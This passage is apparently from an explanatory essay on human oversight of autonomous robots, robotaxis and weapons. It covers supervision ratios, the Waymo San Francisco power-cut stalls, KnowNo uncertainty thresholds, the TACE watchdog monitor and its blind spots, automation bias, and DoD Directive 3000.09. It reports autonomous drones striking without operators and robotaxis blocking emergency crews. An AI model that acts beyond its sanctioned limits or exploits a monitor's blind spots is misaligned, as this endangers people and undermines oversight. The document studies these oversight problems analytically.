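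Steckler also writes that all uncrewed systems still need at least one human pilot, which conflicts with Bondar's account of the V2U. The statement comes from a passage mainly about Ukrainian systems and describes those well, but it is hard to reconcile with the drones recovered in late 2025 if it is meant to cover every drone in the war. Kryzhanivska (2026) reports in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that by December 2026 Russia had several designs that could find, select and strike targets without an operator.

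### Fielding autonomy without showing judgement

An army can field an autonomous weapon as soon as it is willing to accept the weapon's mistakes, so Russia's continued use of the V2U is evidence of what Russia will tolerate as well as what the drone can do. Bondar describes the result as functional independence in combat, as distinct from comprehensive autonomy. Armies want even this limited independence partly because jamming can cut a drone off from its pilot, and the drone is then useless unless it can continue alone.

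The available performance figures do not measure judgement. CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raised the share of drone strikes that reached their targets from about 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent. This is a large military gain, but people had chosen those targets, and a drone that reached the school full of families would count as a success. To measure judgement, an army would also have to count the attacks that a machine rightly declined to make. The Swedish drone that ranked an engineering vehicle as its most valuable target did not have to decide whether to attack, because it was flying over a test range.

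In *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*, Kakissis (2026) reports that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, warned that AI might take the lead in combat decisions as early as 2027. That may happen by then even if machines still can't tell a surrendering soldier from an attacking one.

### Why missile defence needs less judgement

Some weapons have selected and fired at targets automatically for decades with much less controversy. Arkin's example is Phalanx, a gun on US warships that can search for an incoming missile, classify it as a threat, shoot at it and check whether it has been destroyed. The ICRC observes that such defences generally work in controlled settings against clearly defined military objects.

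None of the three hard cases arises with an anti-ship missile. It can't surrender, it has no peaceful use, and its military importance doesn't lapse while it is flying toward the ship. The commander's intent is also simple and stable, because the crew wants the ship to survive. People have made most of the difficult judgements in advance by deciding where the ship will sail and when the gun may fire by itself. Leaving the final decision to a person could get the crew killed, since there may be only seconds to react.

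The earlier formula shows how much the setting matters. Suppose 99 of every 100 objects that approach the ship fast and low are missiles, and the system is no more accurate than before. Only about one in 1,900 of its alarms would then be false, compared with 84 in 100 in the town.

The Red Cross bases its proposals on this difference. ICRC (2022) recommends ruling out autonomous weapons that target people, and limiting the duration, area and scale of use for the rest. In August 2026, ICRC (2026) again proposed restricting autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature. A missile or a tank qualifies, but a school the enemy uses as a headquarters doesn't, because only its use makes it a military objective.

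These restrictions reduce the need for judgement but don't remove it. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery mistook a British Tornado jet for an incoming missile and killed its two crew. Judgement is also needed at sea. The airliner that the Vincennes shot down was on a scheduled flight across the Persian Gulf, so someone had to know that not every aircraft there was an enemy.

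## How far human oversight can be removed

The last step of the argument for oversight is that a person must remain able to supply the reasoning a robot lacks. A person in the loop must approve an action before the robot takes it. A person on the loop watches the robot act and can stop it. With people out of the loop, nobody approves or watches. In the flooded town, an operator in the loop would approve the detour over the hill road. An operator on the loop would watch the robot take the detour and could call it back. An operator out of the loop would learn about the detour when the robot returned.

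One robot can combine these arrangements. It might brake for a child without human involvement, choose its route while an operator watches, and wait for approval before giving medicine to anyone who isn't on its list.

### Reasoning and authority

Supervisors reason for a robot when it can't work out what to do. They also hold authority, which means they decide what the robot may do and answer for the result. Better models reduce the need for supervisors' reasoning but not for their authority.

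Suppose clinic 2 cancels its order and the robot correctly works out that clinic 3 will run out of insulin overnight. The robot can conclude on its own that clinic 3 should get the spare crate. But clinic 2 paid for the crate, and its patients may need it next week. Somebody must have the right to give it away, and must answer to clinic 2 if that turns out badly. Better reasoning would improve the robot's advice, but would not give the robot that right.

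The fourth step follows from the third only where the person's job is to reason, and it weakens as models improve. The case for human authority doesn't depend on the third step and would apply equally to a robot that never made a mistake.

But authority doesn't always require a person to be present. Before the robot leaves, the town's health service could decide that spare medicine goes to whichever clinic needs it most, and accept responsibility for that rule. The robot could then redirect the crate without calling anyone. This works only for cases that people foresee. If clinic 3 has closed and a stranger in the street asks for the insulin, the rule doesn't settle who may decide.

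### How many robots one person can serve

Oversight costs little if one person can look after many robots. A standard formula from research on human-robot teams estimates how many:

robots per person = NT/IT + 1

NT is the time a robot can work before it needs attention, and IT is the time each intervention takes. If each robot works alone for 27 minutes and then needs 3 minutes of help, the operator can help nine others while the first one works, so one person can serve ten robots.

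*MOSAIC* uses a related measure, the share of a robot's time during which an operator must drive it or fix a problem. In the final quarry test this share was 14 per cent, which suggests that one person could run about seven such robots. But the four robots still working took up 78.2 per cent of the operator's time, so the real limit was probably about five. The measure leaves out the time the operator spent just watching.

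The formula also assumes that no two robots need help at the same time. The table keeps the averages of 27 and 3 minutes but uses a standard queueing model in which individual times vary at random. The last column shows what happens if every robot asks for help at once, for instance because a bridge has closed.

| Robots per person | Average wait, requests at random times | Longest wait, all requests at once |
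|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.6 minutes | 12 minutes |
| 7 | 2.9 minutes | 18 minutes |
| 10 | 6.1 minutes | 27 minutes |

With ten robots, the average wait for help is already twice as long as the help itself. A 27-minute wait would use nearly a third of the 90 minutes the medicines can spend unrefrigerated.

### Robotaxis that ask for advice

Nobody at Waymo continuously watches its driverless taxis. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that when a car needs more information, it sends a question to a remote agent, who replies with advice that the car can use or reject. The agent is on call rather than on the loop, because the car has to make contact first. If the car waits for an answer before moving, the agent is in the loop for that decision.

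On 17 February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. The cars were providing more than 400,000 rides a week. Seventy agents working around the clock have 705,600 minutes a week, so they could spend an average of at most about 1.8 minutes on each ride.

The true figure may be much lower, but outsiders can't calculate it. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven companies in its 2026 investigation refused to disclose how often people intervene. Waymo states in a letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) that its cars resolve the vast majority of requests before an agent answers, and that requests per mile have fallen.

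Waymo needs the number of agents per car to keep falling. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reports that the company had 4,000 cars in October and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027. At February's ratio, 20,000 cars would need about 470 agents on duty.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Sometimes a car sent a request for a human agent to confirm that it could go. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution during its early deployment, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

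According to Waymo's (2026) filing to California's utilities regulator, its cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours of the incident. At about 5 p.m. the cars' requests to agents rose far above normal, and agents took longer to answer. Some cars stood still at dark junctions while they waited, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5.55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After more than 96 per cent of these stops, the car drove on by itself. In the remaining cases, people had to retrieve the car. Waymo notes that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic.

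The San Francisco County Transportation Authority refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it appears to confuse the number of stops with the number of cars. It also reports that at least three Waymo cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires. One of these was the substation fire that had caused the power cut.

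Average demand was too low to explain the backlog. If all 7,000 crossings had needed a 30-second check, spread evenly from noon until the suspension, they would have kept about ten agents busy. Waymo had about 70 on duty two months later. The requests must have bunched together, taken much longer than 30 seconds, or reached too few of the agents.

When requests arrive faster than agents can answer them, the queue grows. If agents clear 40 requests a minute and 50 arrive, 200 cars are waiting after 20 minutes, and the next to ask waits five minutes. The waiting cars also block traffic, which may cause other cars to ask for help. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, suggests that poor sorting of requests could have made the delays spiral. He noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so agents may have needed to free particular cars first, which is difficult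 if the system treats each car separately.

Fortune (2025) reports that Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, called the episode an "operational management failure" and not an apparent software failure in the cars. The two aren't entirely separate, because the cars' software made them wait. According to Waymo's letter, a car that loses its connection can drive on and find a place to pull over. In the power cut, by contrast, cars with a working connection stayed at the junction when nobody was free to answer.

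Waymo's main remedy was a way to notify its whole fleet of a regional power cut, so that cars don't need to send a query at each dark traffic light. A company director explained the change at a city hearing in March, as Wang (2026) reports in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. People still supply knowledge that the cars lack, but they do it once for a region instead of thousands of times at junctions. However, one wrong message could mislead every car in the region.

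That fix covers only power cuts. KQED (2026) reported that on 4 July 2026, more than 30 Waymo cars got stuck in the only parking area for the city's fireworks show and blocked it for hours.

### When a robot should ask for help

A robot that asks too often creates a queue, and one that asks too rarely acts on its mistakes. In 2023 Allen Ren and colleagues at Princeton University and Google DeepMind published KnowNo, a method that sets the balance statistically:

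1. The developers collect example situations and mark the right next step in each.
2. A language model gives a confidence to each of several possible steps. The score for an example is 1 minus the model's confidence in the right step.
3. The developers choose how often they will tolerate leaving out the right step, say 10 per cent. With 99 examples, they sort the scores and take the 90th lowest, q.
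4. In use, the robot keeps every option with a confidence of at least 1 − q. If exactly one option remains, the robot acts. Otherwise it asks a person.

Suppose q is 0.75, so the robot keeps options with a confidence of at least 0.25. The operator in the flooded town messages "leave the second one for now". The model assigns a confidence of 0.50 to postponing clinic 2's delivery, 0.35 to cancelling it and 0.10 to leaving the crate by the road. Two options remain, so the robot asks which one the operator meant.

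On average, the options the robot keeps will include the right one in at least 90 per cent of new situations. This holds even if the model's confidences are poor, because the robot then asks more questions. But the new situations must come from the same source as the examples, and a flood may produce situations unlike any of them. The guarantee also covers only the choice of step, so the robot may still drop the crate.

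Later methods aim to reduce needless questions. In *Introspective Planning* (2024), Kaiqu Liang and colleagues had the model consult examples of reasoning about similar instructions before it estimated its uncertainty. Combined with the same statistical technique, this reduced unnecessary requests for clarification. RAX, the system that turns practice into fast programs, uses its "Unsure" error for a similar purpose. None of these methods would reliably catch a planner that has forgotten a suspended job, because the planner may be fully confident that the mission is complete.

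Asking a person for help works only if the person answers correctly. The US National Transportation Safety Board describes a Waymo car that stopped for a school bus and asked a remote agent whether the bus had active signals. The agent replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were extended. There was no crash, and five other vehicles also passed the bus.

In this case the car had identified the right question, but the human check failed. Senator Edward J. Markey's office cites the incident as a reason to doubt the companies' assurances that their cars reject dangerous advice. A car can most easily reject advice that conflicts with its own sensor data, such as a path through a cyclist. It has much less basis for rejecting an answer about something it was already unsure of.

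### An independent safety monitor

Some safeguards have to work even when the robot doesn't notice its own mistake. The Applied Physics Laboratory developed one called TACE, short for Safe Testing of Autonomy in Complex Interactive Environments. TACE runs on board as a watchdog, separate from the robot's AI. It has its own access to the sensors and controls, so a fault in the AI needn't disable it. If the AI tries to exceed the test's limits, TACE takes control of the robot. It also records what happened so that engineers can examine it.

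The braking formula from the inspection-drone example also shows when a monitor must step in. At the same speed and with the same brakes, a drone whose monitor reacts in a tenth of a second needs 24 metres to stop, so the monitor must take over at least that far from the edge of the test range. The calculation doesn't depend on why the AI was flying towards the edge, so engineers can keep the monitor simple enough to test thoroughly.

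A monitor can check anything that engineers can state as a measurable limit:

- position, speed and height
- water depth and the temperature of a crate
- time since the last contact with an operator
- whether a weapon is armed outside its permitted area

Checking that a robot's measurements stay within limits can't detect that it has misread the purpose of its mission. For example, a robot could take insulin to a clinic whose patients have moved to a school without exceeding its speed limit or entering deep water. In war, a drone may attack a building inside its permitted area after families have moved in.

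Better records can help a monitor detect some mission errors. If a dispatch program keeps an accurate list of orders, a monitor can reject "mission complete" while clinic 2's crate is on board and its order still stands. This check catches a forgotten job, but it can miss one that the language model has misunderstood. If the model wrongly records a postponed order as cancelled, the monitor won't flag the crate because the list no longer shows an order for it.

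The laboratory has also worked on AI that regulates itself. In simulation, the AI predicts the effects of its possible actions and receives a penalty for choices that break mission rules. This should reduce how often the watchdog has to step in, but the watchdog is still needed because a badly trained AI may also predict badly.

A monitor also needs a safe action to take. Stopping is a reasonable default for one ground robot in an empty yard, but in San Francisco many driverless cars stopped as a precaution at the same time and blocked streets that fire engines needed.

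### People as supervisors

A stronger objection to human oversight than the scarcity of people is that people are bad at it even when they are available. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge set out the problem in *Ironies of Automation* in 1983. Designers automate the parts of a job that they understand, which leaves the hardest cases to the operator, whose skills fade with less everyday practice. People are also poorly suited to watching a machine that rarely fails. Bainbridge noted that even highly motivated people can't keep up effective visual attention for much more than half an hour when very little happens.

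She also argued that if an organisation uses a computer because it decides better or faster than a person, someone checking its decisions has no good way to tell in real time when they are wrong.

Automation bias makes this worse. It is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough, or to miss a problem because the machine didn't report it. Linda Skitka and colleagues demonstrated both errors in 1999 in a simulated flight task. People who had a very reliable but imperfect computer aid monitored less well than people without one. Some followed its advice even when other instruments, which were always right, contradicted it.

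The Patriot battery that shot down a British jet in 2003 had a human crew. A Defense Science Board review later found that the system was largely automatic and that its operators had been trained to trust the software. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver, who was supposed to watch the road, was looking at a phone.

Some decisions also come too fast for anyone to check. Steckler cites a US official who said that computer vision had raised the military's capacity to process targets from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Anthropic's Claude had raised it to 5,000. If 20 officers split 5,000 targets and each worked eight hours, they would have less than two minutes per target. US forces actually hit about 340 targets a day in the first 38 days of the war with Iran (more than 13,000 in total), which would give the same officers about 28 minutes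 per target. The capacity to generate targets can lead to hurried checks, but a commander still chooses how many to approve.

Engineers and managers can address these objections in several ways. They can call on people only for particular decisions, as Waymo does, instead of having them watch a screen continuously. They can have a reviewer record a judgement before seeing the machine's recommendation. Airport X-ray machines insert images of fake weapons among images of real bags, which keeps screeners alert and measures how many they miss. A robot operator's console could likewise insert plans with known errors among real ones.

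A supervisor doesn't have to be excellent to be useful, either. Let e be the share of the robot's decisions that are wrong, c the share of those errors that a reviewer corrects, and w the share of right decisions that the reviewer spoils. Review reduces the number of errors only if

c × e > w × (1 − e)

Suppose a reviewer corrects 60 per cent of a robot's errors but wrongly changes 1 per cent of its right decisions. If the robot is wrong 10 per cent of the time, review cuts the error rate to 4.9 per cent, but if it is wrong only 1 per cent of the time, the same review raises the rate to about 1.4 per cent. Requiring human approval for every action can therefore reduce errors at first and increase them once the robot improves, even if the reviewer stays just as careful.

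The formula counts all errors equally, so it isn't enough to decide whether a human should review decisions to kill. A commander may accept many needlessly cancelled attacks to prevent one attack on a school. The formula also measures only the quality of decisions. Asaro's moral objection would be a reason to keep the reviewer even if the error rate rose, but a reviewer with no time to deliberate may serve mainly as someone to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact in a crash.

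### How many clean missions are enough

If reviewing every action does little good, an operator may want to stop doing it, and needs evidence that the robot is reliable enough. Suppose the robot fails a share p of its missions, and failures are independent. The chance that it completes n missions without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value at which a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance:

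(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, testers have to run about 3,000 missions without a failure to show with 95 per cent confidence that a robot fails fewer than 1 in 1,000. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4,700. At ten deliveries a day, 3,000 missions take 300 days.

The approximation is inaccurate for very small samples, but the exact formula still works. A single success, such as the Swedish drone's strike on an engineering vehicle, is compatible with a failure rate as high as 95 per cent.

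The missions also have to be independent. Ten robots that run the same software through the same flood may all fail for the same reason. If failures always came in groups of ten, 3,000 missions would provide only as much evidence as 300, and the upper bound on the failure rate would rise to 1 in 100. A mission that a person rescued must count as a failure, or the record will reflect the combined performance of the robot and its supervisor. The record is also weaker evidence once the model is replaced, because the new model may fail where the old one didn't.

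Showing that disasters are rare takes a very large amount of testing. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated that self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they were no deadlier than American drivers. Waymo's fleet would cover that distance in about 69 weeks at February's rate of four million miles a week. Few makers of rescue robots or drones could collect comparable evidence.

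A robot's record, however long, applies only to the conditions it has operated in. In its February letter, Waymo reported 90 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse than human drivers over 127 million miles. The comparison is the company's own, but it is substantial evidence about the fleet's ordinary driving. Neither that record nor the smaller power cuts in which the confirmation checks had worked could show how the fleet would behave when a third of a city lost power.

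Operators can remove oversight in stages, starting with frequent decisions whose mistakes do little harm and can be reversed. A delivery robot could choose its own streets after a few hundred trips without errors, but still need approval to hand medicine to a stranger. Narrowing the mission also helps, because it takes fewer trials to cover the situations a robot could meet in a hospital corridor than in a flooded town.

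### What current rules require

The main policy for American weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which was rewritten in January 2023. The 2023 text requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The appropriate level can vary with the weapon and the situation. The directive does not require a human in the loop, although people often describe it that way.

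The directive defines autonomous weapons much as the Red Cross does, and explicitly includes weapons that a person supervises and can stop. Senior officials must generally approve such a weapon before formal development and again before the military fields it. Supervised weapons that defend ships or bases against sudden or massed attacks are exempt from this review. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review, except for the legal review, when the military need is urgent.

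The directive also requires realistic testing. A weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area that its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator before continuing. A monitor like TACE could enforce the limits on time and area, but it can't check whether an attack still serves the commander's purpose. Steckler advises the department to modernise testing and oversight instead of eliminating them, and to keep meaningful human authority and accountability over the use of force.

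The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey found no federal standards for remote assistance of civilian robotaxis. Its report discusses transmission delays at length, which averaged between 100 and 300 milliseconds one way at the companies that disclosed them. In San Francisco, the harmful delay came from waiting for a person, so a standard for transmission alone would not have covered it.

California has gone further by setting training and licensing standards for remote assistants and requiring companies to report immobilised vehicles, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. The state can also restrict a company's fleet size when public safety requires it. Companies must be able to respond to calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for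 Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*. In one case during the power cut, San Francisco officials waited almost an hour for Waymo to respond.

International talks on autonomous weapons haven't yet produced an obligation for any army to keep a person in or on the loop. Governments have held these talks in Geneva for more than a decade under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. A group of government experts has been working on elements of a possible agreement, but states disagree about whether it should be legally binding. The United States and Russia have both resisted making it so.
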